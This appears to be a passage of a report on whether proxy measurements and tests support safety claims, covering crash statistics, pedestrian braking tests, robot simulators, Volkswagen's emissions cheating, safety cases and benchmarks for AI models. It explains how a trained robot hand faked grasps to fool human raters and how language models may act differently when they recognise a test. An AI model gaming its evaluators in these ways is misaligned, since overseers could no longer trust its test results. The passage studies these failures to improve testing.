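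Tesla's safety reports have been criticised for not accounting for road type when comparing the distance between crashes with driver assistance on against the distance without it and against a national average. Drivers use such systems heavily on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. In an invented example, a car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, whether or not the assistance is on. If 90% of assisted miles are on motorways, the assisted rate is 0.65. If only 30% of unassisted miles are, the unassisted rate is 1.55. The assisted rate is 58% lower only because more of those miles are on motorways.

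Critics also object that Teslas are newer than the average American car, and that Tesla has counted crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar restraints, while the national average came from a broader set of police reports. Separating motorways from other roads addresses only some of the objections. Tesla's figures for assisted driving describe a human and a computer driving together, so they can't show how the computer would do alone. Tesla publishes summaries, whereas Waymo lists the federal report numbers behind its counts, which lets outsiders repeat the analysis.

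The federal order doesn't fill the gap, because it sets different reporting rules for driver-assistance and driverless cars. Since the 2025 change, companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car needed towing, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. They must report it only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. They must still report a driverless crash if the car needed towing, so a simple count of federal reports would make driver assistance look safer than it is.

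## Checking that test results hold in real use

Crash rates describe what cars did on real roads, but regulators and buyers usually want evidence before a product has been used long enough to have a record, so they rely on tests. A test can mislead even if every measurement in it is correct. It may leave out conditions that matter in use, or the developer may have fitted the product to the test, so that it does worse elsewhere. Adding conditions fixes the first problem, but developers can then fit the product to those too.

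### Automatic braking and reflective clothing

Many new cars brake automatically when their sensors detect a pedestrian ahead. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, cite research in which these systems cut police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% but had no such benefit on unlit roads at night. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness.

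In the standard IIHS test, the pedestrian dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey, who work at IIHS, tested other clothes by driving three small SUVs from 2023 at 25 mph towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Strips in those places help human drivers recognise a walking person's movement. The researchers tested each outfit with no road lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

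In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of 55 trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Subaru Forester in one of 53. For each condition, the paper gives the average speed reduction instead of a collision rate. A reduction of 0% means the car hit the dummy without slowing, and any average below 100% means at least one collision. The table shows the low-beam results for the Honda and the Mazda.

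| Clothing | CR-V, unlit | CR-V, 10 lux | CR-V, 20 lux | CX-5, unlit | CX-5, 10 lux | CX-5, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier night-time test. That test used the standard dummy, which wore no high-visibility clothing.

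The experiment had only two or three trials per condition. The strips were also on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA used certified high-visibility shirts and trousers instead, and tested four newer cars, again at 25 mph.

| Night runs without a collision | Standard clothing | High-visibility clothing |
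|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The Accord braked for the dummy in three of the five runs with standard clothing but never in high-visibility clothing, although the bottom row suggests that clothing makes no difference. Five runs are too few to show whether clothing affects this one car. If it had no effect, all three of the Accord's responses would still fall in the standard-clothing runs one time in 12. The evidence for an effect is stronger because another Honda also failed to brake for high-visibility clothing in the IIHS tests. The Camry's five runs without a collision are also weak evidence, since they are compatible with a collision rate as high as 45%.

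None of the 2019 models of these cars avoided the dummy at night in AAA's earlier tests, so 12 out of 20 is a big improvement. IIHS says carmakers have been responding to its ratings, which now emphasise performance at night. Fitting a product to a test can therefore save lives if the test resembles real driving. But Kidd and Spivey warn that strict specifications for the dummy may encourage carmakers to design systems too narrowly around it.

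### Comparing a simulator with reality

Testers can try many more outfits and lighting levels in a simulator than on a test track, but they then have to check the simulator. Robotics researchers do this by taking several *policies*, the learned programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and running each one on the same tasks in simulation and on a real robot. They then compare the success rates.

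The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added a measure of ranking errors called *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, they find the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate among those pairs. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so it is 0 when the simulator ranks the policies perfectly.

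Suppose three policies succeed 70%, 68% and 30% of the time in real use. If a simulator swaps the ranking of the first two, its mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0) / 3, or about 0.013. If it swaps the last two instead, the MMRV is (0 + 0.38 + 0.38) / 3, or about 0.25. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the first error hardly matters.

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes, and compared it with real robots over about 1,500 runs. On three tasks with a Google robot, the average r was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 0.056. An easier method, measuring how far each policy's actions depart from recorded demonstrations, had an average r of only 0.31 and an average MMRV of 0.375. Distance from a human driver's path was a similarly poor predictor of how well a driving model drives.

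The 0.92 figure comes from six policies, three of which were the same model at different stages of training, including the very beginning. A simulator doesn't have to be accurate to distinguish a policy at the start of training from a finished one. It's harder to distinguish two good policies, which a developer has to do when deciding which version to release.

The simulator's colours strongly affected the results. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one retouched version. The researchers then wrapped a real arm in gift paper and found that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than another policy, as in simulation. In a separate test with drawers, correcting the background and the drawer but not the arm made the ranking of policies worse than correcting nothing. Even with everything corrected, simulated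 and real success rates differed by about 14 percentage points.

SIMPLER can still serve its purpose despite that error, because Li and colleagues wanted to show developers which policy is better and say they did not aim to reproduce real behaviour exactly. But a safety case usually needs the failure rate itself.

### A correct ranking with the wrong failure rate

In this invented example, robots run by four policies carry glasses to a table, and a run fails if the glass breaks. A robot can break a glass by misjudging where it is or by letting it slip. The simulated glass isn't slippery, so the simulator reproduces only the failures from misjudgment, but slips cause four-fifths of each policy's real failures.

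| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real breakages per 1,000 runs | Simulated breakages per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 500 | 100 |
| B | 60% | 92% | 400 | 80 |
| C | 70% | 94% | 300 | 60 |
| D | 80% | 96% | 200 | 40 |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0. If the highest breakage rate allowed is 5%, policy D passes in simulation with 4% but breaks a glass in 20% of real runs.

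*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for a surgical robot in simulation, also reports the *mean bias error*, the average of simulated success minus real success. In this example, the bias is (40 + 32 + 24 + 16) / 4 = 28 points, which would reveal the problem. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so testers also need the average size of the errors.

A developer who knows about the bias might multiply every simulated failure rate by five. This works for policies A to D but not for a new policy, E, that always locates the glass correctly but lets it slip in 25% of runs. The simulator shows E succeeding every time and ranks it first, although D is better in reality. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that simulators tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that enters new situations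 or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

### Learned world models

SIMPLER uses scenes assembled by hand. Newer simulators are often *world models*, AI models that generate video of what would happen next. The tester supplies a starting image, the policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy reacts to those. A person or another AI model then judges from the video whether the task succeeded. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that this method preserved the relative ranking of policies. The world model imitated arm movements well but had trouble generating realistic contact between the robot and objects, which is where many manipulation failures occur.

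Reported agreement has since become very high. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares a world model's results with real results for six policies, using 90 matched sessions for each. The correlation was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002. With only six policies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.85 to almost 1. The world model received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, apparently from the real sessions, so the policies never had to react to generated images as they would in a closed-loop test. A policy not yet run on a real robot would have no recorded actions to supply.

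World models tend to make tasks look easier than they are, which is the more dangerous direction of error. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this, though the comparison had only five real runs for each policy and task. One cause, identified in *DreamTrue* (2026), is that existing models often generate a completed task after a failed grasp. Based on a line fitted to the baseline model's results, a policy that never succeeds in reality would appear to succeed about 9% of the time.

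Further training cut the average size of the error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The remaining errors almost cancelled out, leaving a mean bias of 0.4 points. But *DreamTrue* used a physics simulator as its reference, so these figures measure how well one simulator reproduces another.

The automated judge needs checking too. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* used GPT-5 to decide which generated videos showed success. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked its automated judge on 48 real robot videos labelled by people, half of them failures. Even a judge that recognised all 24 failures could, by the 3/n rule, still mistake about 12% of failures for successes. Generated videos may also contain errors that a check on real videos doesn't cover, such as an object that jumps into the gripper.

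### Testing real robots in many places

Testing a real robot on one laboratory bench can be as narrow as testing in a simulator, even though *AutoEval* (2025) calls tests that people run on real robots the gold standard. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) spread the testing across seven universities. Evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The researchers combined 612 such comparisons of seven policies into a ranking.

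To check that ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total. RoboArena's ranking matched the full results more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. The comparison favours RoboArena somewhat, because its ranking and the full results came from the same tasks. Still, a general-purpose robot will face varied tasks, and the conventional test sampled few of them.

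RoboArena used one type of robot arm. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four types of robot, from a low-cost arm to a humanoid, and made 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. In a second set of tests, they first trained the policies on 100 demonstrations of each task. Agreement between the rankings on different robots, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

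A policy's lead on one robot is thus weak evidence that it will lead on another. Each robot had its own five tasks, so the rankings could have differed because of the tasks as much as the robots. Rankings without task-specific training were also poor predictors of rankings with it, which matters to a company that buys a general policy and retrains it for its own factory.

Task success is a poor proxy for safety. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated household tasks with separate safety rules, such as not spilling or tipping things over. Between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a rule. Some policies appeared 78–83% safe mainly because they often did nothing. Of the runs in which these policies touched an object, 30–54% broke a rule.

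After extra training on safe demonstrations, one policy touched objects in 84% of runs, up from 41%, while the share of those runs with a violation fell from 54% to 21%. Multiplying these figures shows that violations fell only from about 22% to 18% of all runs. A tester who looked only at the share of all runs would see little improvement in a policy that had become much safer to use. Peng and colleagues found partial agreement between results in their simulation and on a physical arm, and call simulation a useful but imperfect indication of real safety problems.

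### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen deliberately tailored its diesel cars to an emissions test. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule makes results comparable between cars, and regulators treated those results as a proxy for pollution on the road.

Volkswagen's software checked whether the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure matched the pattern of the official emissions test, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. If they matched, it turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes in *Learn About Volkswagen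 Violations*.

The laboratory instruments were accurate, but a clean car and a Volkswagen with this software would both pass the test. By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, a pass was therefore almost no evidence that a car ran clean on the road, and repeating the test could not change that. The carmakers' own checks on cars in use and the EPA's laboratory checks had not revealed the problem either.

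Measurements on the road led to the discovery that Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels, including a Volkswagen Jetta and a Passat. The results prompted the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate. In September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained defeat devices, software that turned on full emissions controls only during official tests, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

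In September 2017 the European Union began requiring new car models to pass a road test, with portable equipment measuring the exhaust, as well as a laboratory test. The road test shows whether the laboratory results hold outside. The laboratory test remains useful because traffic, hills and weather make road results harder to compare. A similar comparison between test results and real use is needed for language models that recognise a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

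### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

A product can also come to exploit a test without anyone intending it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on human judgements. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A program called a reward predictor learned to give each clip a score, r, such that

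P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If clip 1 scores one point more than clip 2, the predicted chance that people will choose clip 1 is about 73%. A simulated one-legged robot then practised whatever earned high scores, and it learned to do backflips with about 900 of these choices from people.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. People judging the flat image could not tell this from a real grasp, so they approved both. Their judgment of the image was a proxy for the construct, a real grasp, and training pushed the robot towards the proxy, much as Goodhart's law predicts.

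The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. The lines addressed that trick but can't rule out others that look right from the same camera. The timing of feedback matters too. When Christiano and colleagues collected judgements only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The predictor's training data came from early play and didn't include this behaviour.

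The automated judges that now score robot videos are open to the same problem. The evaluations described above used them to score already-trained policies. If a developer instead trains a policy to satisfy such a judge inside a world model, errors in the judge or the world model can raise the policy's score. For example, if the world model shows a failed grasp as successful, the judge would reward the policy for a grasp that missed.

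### Making tests harder to fit

An unannounced test prevents a company from preparing a special sample or adjusting the product beforehand, but the test also has to differ from the published procedure. An unannounced test using the usual laboratory driving schedule would not have caught Volkswagen, because its software detected that schedule. After the scandal, the EPA told carmakers it was adding evaluations designed to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

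Sampling from real use makes the conditions harder to predict. If a product fails in a share p of the conditions it meets, a tester who draws k of them at random has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

of including at least one in which it fails. For p = 10% and k = 20, the chance is 88%. For p = 1%, it is only 18%, and the tester needs about 300 draws to reach 95%. Random sampling can therefore miss rare conditions such as a road worker at night, so testers should also choose some conditions because they have a reason to expect trouble.

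Testers can keep some of these conditions secret until the product is finished. Once developers have seen the results and adjusted the product, those conditions lose their value as a secret test, so testers need new ones for the next version. Publishing the old ones still helps, because developers can then fix the failures. AAA recommends adding more kinds of clothing to pedestrian tests, as do Kidd and Spivey.

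A second instrument also helps if it is independent of the first, like the laser scanner in the factory robot's cage. A pressure sensor in the gripper would have exposed the false grasp. The developer must not use the second instrument's readings to tune the product, since a robot rewarded for pressure might learn to press its fingers together with nothing between them.

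## Putting a proxy into a safety case

A developer that has checked its sensors, surrogates and tests still has to connect the results to a safety claim. In a safety case, the author has to write out every step of that connection, which lets a reviewer see the weak steps. The sentence "the car passed all 3,000 pedestrian tests against a target of 99.9%, so it is safe around pedestrians" omits these steps, although a safety case can use the same tests.

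### A worked fragment

All the figures in this example are invented. A robotaxi developer wants to support the following claim:

> This version of the car injures fewer than one pedestrian per million miles when it drives on surface streets in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.

The proxy is the share of conflicts in which the car responds too late or too weakly. A conflict is a moment when the car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes or steers. The developer randomly samples 3,000 conflicts from recorded drives in the city and re-runs them in a world model with the new software driving. An automated judge checks the video of each re-run and finds no failed responses.

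By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 conflicts with 95% confidence. The fleet encounters about 500 conflicts per million miles, so it should have fewer than 0.5 failed responses over that distance. The claim would hold even if every failure injured a pedestrian.

| Question | Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the signal show the physical state? | If the judge passes a video, the car in it responded properly | The judge caught 60 of 100 failures that people had labelled | It caught only 1 of the 10 that happened at night | People review every night run |
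| Does that state predict the harm? | The car injures pedestrians only after a failed response | Every pedestrian injury involving earlier versions followed one | Another driver could knock someone under the car | A separate claim covers moving off after a collision |
| Does the test stand for real use? | The 3,000 runs represent the conflicts the car will meet | Random sampling; matching results from staged runs on a track | The car's records omit pedestrians it never detected | The sample also draws on footage from roadside cameras |
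| Does the number support the claim? | The car fails too rarely to injure one pedestrian per million miles | No failures in 3,000 runs; 500 conflicts per million miles | A software update could change the failure rate | The claim covers one version, and each update gets new runs |

Some of these answers only reduce the problem. Roadside cameras cover only some streets, so the sample will still lack pedestrians whom neither the cameras nor the car recorded. The claim about moving off after a collision needs its own tests, and if it fails, so does the top claim. The short form omits all of this and would read the same even if the judge missed every failure at night.

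### When the detector misses failures

Let p be the car's true failure rate and s the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of failures it catches. Each run then has a probability of p × s of producing a detected failure. If the judge detects none in n runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound for p × s, not for p:

p × s ≤ 3/n, so p ≤ 3/(n·s).

The table shows the bound for 3,000 runs without a detected failure.

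| Share of failures the judge catches | Upper bound on the failure rate | Upper bound on injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1 in 600 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 5 |

The judge's 60% detection rate is an average over 100 labelled failures, 90 of which happened by day. It applies to the new software only if that software's failures have the same mix of day and night. If they all happen at night, the judge catches 10% of them and the bound is five times the limit in the claim. The developer would then need 30,000 runs without a detected failure to bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000.

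Having people review the night runs is cheaper. If they catch 95% of failures, the worst case is that the car fails only by day, when the judge caught 59 of 90 labelled failures (66%). That gives a bound of 1 in 656 conflicts, or 0.76 injuries per million miles, so the claim holds again, though with less margin than under the original figure of 0.5.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and randomly sampled from the conditions in the claim, and that neither the car nor the judge changes during the test. It also treats s as known. With 59 catches out of 90, the judge's true daytime sensitivity could be as low as about 55%, which would raise the bound to 0.91 injuries.

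People can also only label the failures they have found, which are probably the most conspicuous ones, so the judge will catch a larger share of the labelled failures than of the rest. To check this, the developer can cause failures deliberately, for example by switching off pedestrian detection in some runs, and count how many the judge reports. These planted failures may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the resulting estimate is still likely to be too high.

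### What the main frameworks ask about measurement

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case. It defines safety performance indicators broadly, as performance metrics related to safety. The engineer Philip Koopman, who helped draft the standard, proposed a narrower definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). In his definition, an indicator consists of a metric and a threshold and is tied to one claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

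Many useful metrics don't qualify as evidence in a safety case. A measure of smooth cornering shows only passenger comfort unless the developer can name the safety claim it supports. A camera's 1% rate of missed detections doesn't qualify by itself either, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the car's other sensors detect.

One indicator is rarely enough, even with a good threshold. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child hit on a school crossing by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would accept this, despite the much lower total. He proposes several separate requirements, such as no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, and a car must meet all of them.

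AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers components that have learned from data, such as a pedestrian detector. It has six stages: setting the component's role in the vehicle's safety, writing its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces an argument and evidence. The developer introduces the proxy when writing the requirements. "Detect pedestrians early enough to stop" might become "locate 99% of pedestrians within 50 metres", and the developer has to justify the substitution. In the data stage, the developer checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, so a developer with few night images would have to explain why those are enough.

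In Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield and Rushby proposed, arguments should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. In the worked fragment, getting from a failure rate per conflict to an injury rate per mile requires the figure of 500 conflicts per million miles. The developer therefore has to state that figure as a claim and support it, which the short form doesn't require.

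The method also requires the developer to respond to every defeater by defeating the objection, mitigating it, or accepting it as a *residual doubt*, a risk that whoever approves the system knowingly takes on. The gap in the roadside cameras' coverage would be one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that monitoring detects all new cyber attacks within a day.

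Users of Assurance 2.0 have to set their own thresholds for how much evidence is enough, depending on the system and the risk. The framework doesn't produce an overall score, because its developers argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case (*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024)). This avoids false precision, but it also means that two competent reviewers can disagree about whether to approve the same case.

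### Monitoring after release

Once the cars are in service, the developer can check the claims against what happens. In the worked fragment, one indicator could be conflicts per million miles, with a threshold of 650. Above about 656, the bound on injuries exceeds one per million miles and the evidence no longer supports the top claim.

Suppose the fleet records 1,400 conflicts in its first 2 million miles, or 700 per million. The claim about conflicts is then false, and the bound on injuries rises from 0.76 to 1.07 per million miles. The car may still injure fewer than one pedestrian per million miles, but the developer can no longer claim this with the same confidence.

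Counting injuries directly would take longer. If the fleet drives 2 million miles a month and its injury rate is exactly at the limit, it will injure an average of two pedestrians a month, and five or more in about 5% of months. Setting an alarm at five injuries a month would give few false alarms. But if the true rate were twice the limit, the fleet would reach five in only 37% of months, and more pedestrians would be injured while the developer waited for the alarm.

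For the same reason, one injury doesn't refute the claim. Koopman's definition allows for a budget, such as one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. Only the whole fleet's records can show whether a particular incident fits within the budget or belongs to a worrying trend, so the car involved often can't respond to the violation on its own.

Somebody at the company therefore needs the authority to act when the count crosses the threshold. They can show that the count was wrong, gather more evidence, change the software or narrow the operating conditions, for example by keeping the cars off the road at night. If the claim still lacks support, the company has to withdraw the safety case and stop the driving that depends on it. Agreeing on these rules before launch is safer, because afterwards the company has revenue to lose, which gives it a reason to move the threshold.

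### What current rules require

The UN rules for driverless cars, which require a safety case, are now UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A companion text serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a draft of the companion text, found no quantitative performance requirements, only qualitative ones such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

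Authorities therefore have to judge whether the proxies and pass marks a manufacturer chose are adequate. Under the draft, an authority could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Manufacturers would have to investigate safety-relevant events on the road, report them and use what they learned. Those events are still being defined. In October 2026 the European Commission suggested amendments that would refine the classes of reportable events and require a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs).

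NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that countries that signed the agreement behind the companion text should start a process to adopt some or all of that text, or explain in writing why they can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write it into its own regulations.

Britain will apply the UN regulation, including its safety case requirement, when it approves vehicle types. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation, for which a car must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The Act also requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

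The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on those principles, rejects a numerical target. Early British fleets will be too small to show statistically whether they meet one, crash records vary in quality between police forces, and crash counts arrive too late to inform authorisation decisions. The draft instead lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government believes that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as such drivers.

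That inference uses behaviour as a surrogate for harm, and it needs supporting evidence. A car could anticipate hazards well in an assessment and still fail in a way that no human driver would. The Act provides a later check by requiring the transport secretary to publish an annual assessment of how the cars perform. The draft also says that comparisons with human drivers should use similar places and drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

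A company will be legally responsible for keeping each authorised car up to standard. If a car no longer meets the test, the regulator can issue notices and fines, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company may also be prosecuted if it misleads regulators about safety, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). Much of the detail is unsettled, and the government plans the secondary legislation for the second half of 2027 (UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*).

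In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance covering the whole life of medical devices that use AI. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant groups of patients, which could expose an error like the pulse oximeter's, and describe how they will monitor the device after sale. Taylor reports that finalising the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

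### Do safety cases improve safety?

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had been judged safe in its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry and published the Nimrod Review in 2009, concluded that the safety case had been the best chance to find the fatal risk, and that this chance was missed.

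The military had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's base took part in writing it, and few knew it existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). According to Parallel Project Training's summary of the review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups.

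The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork partly because the Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was a poor proxy for its present safety because the aircraft were ageing and the air force had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s. Anyone who had asked whether past flights were representative of current use would have had reason to look again at the fuel system.

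Haddon-Cave found the same habits in other military safety cases. The people writing them set out to argue that a system was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and auditors checked the process more than the substance. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. He wanted to keep safety cases, and still describes them as "invaluable" when used properly.

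It is hard to tell from the research whether he is right. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main review of their effectiveness relied on interviews and published literature, and the literature contained very little systematic empirical work. Habli and Hawkins also helped write AMLAS, so they have a stake in the method. *Safety Cases* adds that few other safety practices have better evidence, and that the useful comparison is with alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards.

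Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, is more critical. She warned that people writing a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it, and stated that some industries using safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that she gave no source for the accident rates and that North Sea data don't support them. He cites a 2003 review for the British safety regulator, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how offshore companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case.

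Neither source settles the question, because Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore rules and the 2003 review collected perceived benefits, not accident rates. Wilkinson proposes countering confirmation bias with a strong regulator that challenges each case. Such a regulator needs access to more than the headline result. In the worked fragment, a regulator who received only the 3,000 passes could not discover the judge's weakness at night. The regulator would also need the labelled failures, the time of day of each one and the judge's verdict on it.

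## What tests of frontier AI models measure

Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have no physical sensors to check. Their instruments are sets of questions, simulated tasks, automated graders that mark the results and monitors that watch a model as it works. The four questions about a proxy still apply, with small changes:

1. *Does the signal show what the model did?* A grader can mark a correct answer wrong because it is in an unexpected format.
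2. *Does that predict the harm?* A model may answer virology questions better than virologists but be of little help to a beginner in a laboratory.
3. *Does the test stand for real use?* A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.
4. *Does the number support the claim?* If a model solves every task, its ability is at least that high, but a claim that it is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper limit.

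### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Almost all the benchmarks had a weakness in their definitions, tasks, scoring or the conclusions their developers drew.

About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some benchmarks reused questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so the examiners had chosen numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on those questions doesn't show how well a model handles large numbers.

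Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and another gets 75. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the 95% margin of error on that 5-point gap is about ±12 points, so the second model could easily be the better one.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and covers published research, so it doesn't describe the tests developers now run privately before a release.

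*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) asks for convergent and discriminant evidence from benchmarks, as Cronbach and Meehl did for psychological tests. Safety benchmarks often lack discriminant evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 finding that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general capability. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as safer.

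A model's ability can also exceed the range a benchmark can measure, as the radiation dose exceeded the range of the ion chambers in the Therac-25. In June 2026 the testing organisation METR (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

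### Automated graders and monitors

The simplest grader checks whether an answer exactly matches a key. About 81% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching for at least some tasks. This method needs few resources and is consistent, but it may reject "0.5" when the key says "1/2". About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format, so their scores partly measured formatting skill. Bean and colleagues recommend testing that skill separately.

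Developers often use another AI model to grade longer answers, and 17% of the benchmarks were graded this way at least in part. The grader needs to be checked against a reference measurement, usually a sample that people have marked. Bean and colleagues also used a model to discard irrelevant papers from their review, and checked it against human decisions on 50 papers. It scored 84% on a measure that combines the relevant papers it missed with the irrelevant ones it kept, so the review probably lost a few relevant papers.

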